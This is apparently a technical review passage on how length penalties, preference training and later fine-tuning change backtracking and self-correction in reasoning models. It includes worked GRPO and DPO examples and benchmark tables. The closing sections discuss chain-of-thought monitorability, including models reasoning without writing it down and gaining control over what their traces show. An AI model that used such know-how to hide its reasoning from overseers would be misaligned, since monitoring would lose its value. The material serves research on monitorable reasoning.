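$$0.30\,h+0.01\,(1-h)>0.20$$

which means that h must be above about 66%. With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the average gain is only 0.155. Training then removes backtracking everywhere, and accuracy on the hard questions falls from 80% to 50%. If 80% of the questions are hard, the model backtracks on all of them, including the easy ones.

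Unlike a preference label, this reward reflects how much backtracking helps on each kind of question. It removes backtracking when the developer's penalty for the extra tokens exceeds the reward for the extra right answers. Developers can easily set the penalty too high. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the text Qwen3-8B wrote after its first candidate answer on Math500 raised its accuracy by only about 0.022 per 1,000 tokens. A penalty of 0.1 would discourage the model from writing that text, even though doing so eliminated two thirds of its errors.

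GRPO makes the penalty more severe on easy questions than these averages suggest. Suppose all eight rollouts for an easy question are right and four of them backtrack. Without a length penalty, every advantage would be zero. With it, the backtracking rollouts earn 0.2 less reward than the direct ones and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the direct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the backtracking ones get −1. On a hard question, the mix of right and wrong answers raises the standard deviation to about 0.46, and backtracking rollouts get an average advantage of only +0.11. Backtracking would survive only if at least roughly 90% of the questions were hard.

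### Relaxing the penalty on hard questions

*Apriel-Reasoner* tried to avoid this problem by making the penalty depend on difficulty. It trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calls, using a method related to GRPO. It started from a standard penalty that is zero up to 14,000 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at the 16,000-token limit.

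Their version multiplies the penalty on a right answer by the question's *solve rate*, the share of its eight rollouts that are right. If only one of the eight is right and it is 15,000 tokens long, it gets a reward of about 0.94, compared with 0.5 under the standard penalty. Wrong answers and unfinished ones still get the full penalty.

The model isn't given the solve rate used to compute the reward, so it still has to estimate difficulty from the question or from its own progress. If it can't, the new penalty only acts as a weaker version of the old one. In the example above, multiplying the penalty by the solve rate would lower the share of hard questions needed from 66% to 52%, assuming that half the rollouts backtrack.

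The table shows accuracy and average response length on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

| Benchmark | Before training | Standard penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3%, 16,600 tokens | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA | 68.8%, 10,500 tokens | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4%, 3,500 tokens | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
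| LiveCodeBench | 61.4%, 14,900 tokens | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

The difficulty-aware penalty gave higher accuracy on all four benchmarks. The difference is largest on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems. The 1.7-point difference on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, is better evidence because it is about three standard errors.

Responses on MMLU-Pro already averaged far below 14,000 tokens, yet they became about half as long. Few responses of that length could have incurred a penalty in training, so penalizing long responses probably shortened short ones too. The comparison includes no run without a length penalty, so it can't rule out that another part of the training shortened them.

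On the six AIME problems that the standard-penalty model solved less than a quarter of the time, the difficulty-aware penalty raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. Correct answers to these problems also grew from 21,766 to 23,259 tokens. On the 19 easiest problems, correct answers shrank from 6,170 to 5,818 tokens and accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. Some of these changes in accuracy are probably due to chance, because the developers grouped the problems by the standard-penalty model's own results. The hard group would therefore include problems on which that model had been unlucky, and the easy group problems on which it had been lucky.

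### Shorter traces with as many backtracks

*Apriel-Reasoner* also compares the model's reasoning before and after training with the difficulty-aware penalty. AIME traces had about as many steps after training, but the steps in correct responses used roughly 35% fewer tokens. Backtracking rose slightly as a share of steps, so the number of backtracks per trace probably didn't fall. The model saved tokens by wording its steps more concisely and repeating itself less.

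Two rarer behaviours also increased, subgoal setting from 0.5% to 1.4% of steps and backward chaining from almost none to 1.0%. Together with verification and backtracking, they made up about 17% of steps after training, up from 11% before.

Concise wording makes backtracking more likely to survive a length penalty because fewer extra tokens are penalized. If the 2,000 extra tokens in the example became 1,300, the penalty for backtracking would fall from 0.20 to 0.13, and backtracking would survive in a mixture with only 41% hard questions.

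The developers describe these changes but do not claim to know their cause. The reward for correct answers could have increased verification and backtracking while the length penalty reduced them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to count the same behaviours in a model trained without the length penalty.

### Preferring the shorter correct answer

Developers can also train a model to be brief with preference pairs. They sample several answers to a question, then mark the shortest correct one as preferred and a longer one as rejected.

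As in Zhao and colleagues' judge test, a pair of two correct answers records the cost of backtracking but not its benefit.

In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose easy training questions, keeping only those the model answered correctly in all 16 attempts, and paired the shortest attempt at each with the longest. They wanted the model to stop reasoning too long on easy questions but keep exploring on hard ones. By the calculation above, backtracking has almost no value on the training questions, so this depends on the model distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

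Hong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 on about 800 pairs of answers. Ordinary DPO shortened its MATH-500 responses by 33% with almost no change in accuracy (92.2% before and 92.0% after). Their own loss, which compares the two answers' average probability per token, shortened responses by 52% and lowered accuracy to 91.4%. MATH-500 is a weak test of whether backtracking survives on hard problems, because most of its questions are easy for this model. Hong and colleagues also report that accuracy held up on a wider set of benchmarks, including AIME 2024.

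### When both answers become less likely

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, got worse results from DPO with the same 7-billion-parameter model. In their baseline, the preferred answer was the shortest correct one. The rejected answer was either a correct one at least 1.5 times as long or a longer wrong one. They then trained on the same pairs with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

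The extra term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer y_w, weighted by λ. The token counts in the table cover only correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Tokens on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| DPO | 51.3% | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| DPO with the extra term | 55.8% | 92.8% | 2,373 |

DPO lowered accuracy most in programming, from 31.3% to 17.0% on LiveCodeBench. After DPO, however, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model scored the same as before on LiveCodeBench and slightly better on two of the three mathematics competitions.

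DPO can harm a model in this way because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected one by 30. The difference grows by 20, so the loss falls, even though the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 pairs and found that both probabilities fell in 75.4% of them and both rose in 21.2%. The preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4%.

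Both probabilities fall when the two answers are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient. Suppose a model has only two weights, the preferred answer's gradient is (1, 1) and the rejected answer's is (3, 1). DPO moves the weights along the difference, (−2, 0). For a small step, this changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$(1,1)\cdot(-2,0)=-2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(3,1)\cdot(-2,0)=-6$$

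Pairs that favour short answers are prone to this problem. Both answers come from the same model and share many steps, and the longer one usually has the larger gradient because it contains more tokens.

The extra term increases the coefficient on the preferred answer's gradient. If that coefficient becomes 2.25 in the example, the model's weights move along (−0.75, 1.25). The preferred answer's log-probability now rises by 0.5, while the rejected answer's still falls, by 1.

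When both answers become less likely, other text must become more likely, and it may be worse than either. For example, in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary and reversed reasoning problems and then applied DPO, which suppressed the less-preferred reasoning but shifted probability towards irrelevant outputs.

Hong and colleagues argue that likelihood terms of this kind make it harder to learn a preference for short answers. They cite results in which supervised fine-tuning alone shortened MATH-500 responses by only 10%, while a method that combines it with a preference term shortened them by 26%. Neither method is DPO with an added likelihood term. Pan and colleagues tested that combination, and it made responses shorter than DPO alone did.

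ChainPrune itself combines the extra term with better pairs. It merges equivalent steps from 16 attempts at a problem into a tree, then looks for a correct path with few steps and few tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.3% on AIME 2024 and 93.0% on MATH500, where correct answers averaged 2,170 tokens.

A panel of language models also judged each reasoning step on MATH500. Invalid reflections, meaning attempted checks or corrections that achieved nothing, fell from 124 to 47. Traces had about half as many steps, which explains much of this drop. The judges had no separate category for reflections that worked, so the counts don't show how many useful corrections survived. The extra term wouldn't directly preserve them, because it reinforces the short preferred answer and DPO still makes a "Wait" in the rejected answer less likely.

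### Later fine-tuning without long reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a finished reasoning model again, for example to follow instructions better or to refuse harmful requests. The new examples may contain only an answer. Training on them teaches the model to skip the reasoning in which it would backtrack, even if none of them discourages backtracking.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. If 90% of the examples answer immediately and 10% reason first, a model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart will eventually reason about 10% of the time. Mixing in reasoning data therefore works best when the model can recognise which requests call for reasoning, for example because they are all mathematics problems or have a tag in the prompt.

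In the Olmo 3 family, self-correction nearly disappeared after a second round of fine-tuning on examples without reasoning traces, the clearest count of such a loss so far. By contrast, Peng and colleagues included many mathematics problems in their safety training, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose slightly. This fits the idea that mixing in reasoning problems protects self-correction, but they used reinforcement learning, which lets the model keep writing its own traces and could also explain the result.

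In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), researchers examined a model every 50 training iterations and found that its answers became more accurate while less of its written reasoning was correct. They counted reasoning as correct only if it contained no false statements and skipped no steps, so part of the decline may come from steps the model no longer wrote down.

The model's performance in other domains began to fall rapidly when its reasoning stopped growing and started to shorten, and it fell further as the reasoning became shorter. The shorter reasoning may not have caused this decline, since prolonged training on one kind of task could produce both.

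### Training on the model's own samples

Another remedy is to include text that the model wrote before the new training. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models to imitate a stronger model's actions on long tasks. The examples left the reasoning block empty, which might teach the student to stop reasoning. To limit this, they added a KL loss on a set of the student's own earlier outputs.

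This loss grows as the student's predictions on those outputs move away from the original model's. If the original model wrote "Wait" at a dead end 40% of the time, the loss discourages the student from moving far from 40% there. Reasoning data from another model would teach the student that model's habits, and might not include the mistakes this student tends to make.

When reasoning was switched back on, the student still reasoned in its own style but acted more like its stronger teacher. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty block raised Qwen3-4B's rate to 35%. Although the student kept its general style of reasoning, finding out whether it still backtracked as often would require counting its backtracks.

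Developers may also be able to repair a chain of thought after training has made it less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a training stage that encourages the chain of thought to contain as much information as possible about the model's output. This stage substantially restored that information in models that had lost some of it when trained to reason more briefly. A more informative chain of thought makes a model easier to monitor, but doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at correcting its errors.

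### Fewer written backtracks without lost ability

A model can backtrack less without losing ability if it makes fewer mistakes or does more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without a written chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, which means it predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence of this relationship.

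Some architectural changes have the same effect, according to OpenAI. draganover's post gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped transformer. In Cui and Ye's study, Huginn, another looped transformer, revised its answers without writing anything.

Better pretraining could therefore explain why a new generation of models writes fewer backtracks than the last, but not why backtracks drop during a single post-training run, where the base model stays the same. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. A drop during post-training could reflect a change in what the model writes down as well as in how it solves problems.

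A model may backtrack rarely at a low reasoning-effort setting and often at a high one, so researchers should compare models at several settings before concluding that one has lost the ability to backtrack. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) notes that each model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family has about five or six such settings.

Inserting errors into a model's reasoning, with and without an added "Wait", would help distinguish the possible explanations for why it backtracks less after training. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

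| Explanation | Recovery from inserted errors | Recovery with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|
| It makes fewer mistakes | unchanged | unchanged |
| It corrects mistakes without writing about them | unchanged | unchanged |
| It has lost the habit of rechecking | lower | mostly restored |
| It can no longer find or fix the mistake | lower | still lower |

Tsui's results for Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off resemble the third row, because the model rarely recovered from errors in its own response until Tsui added "Wait". Someone who only counted its backtracks would have concluded that it couldn't correct these errors, but in most cases it only needed a prompt to continue.
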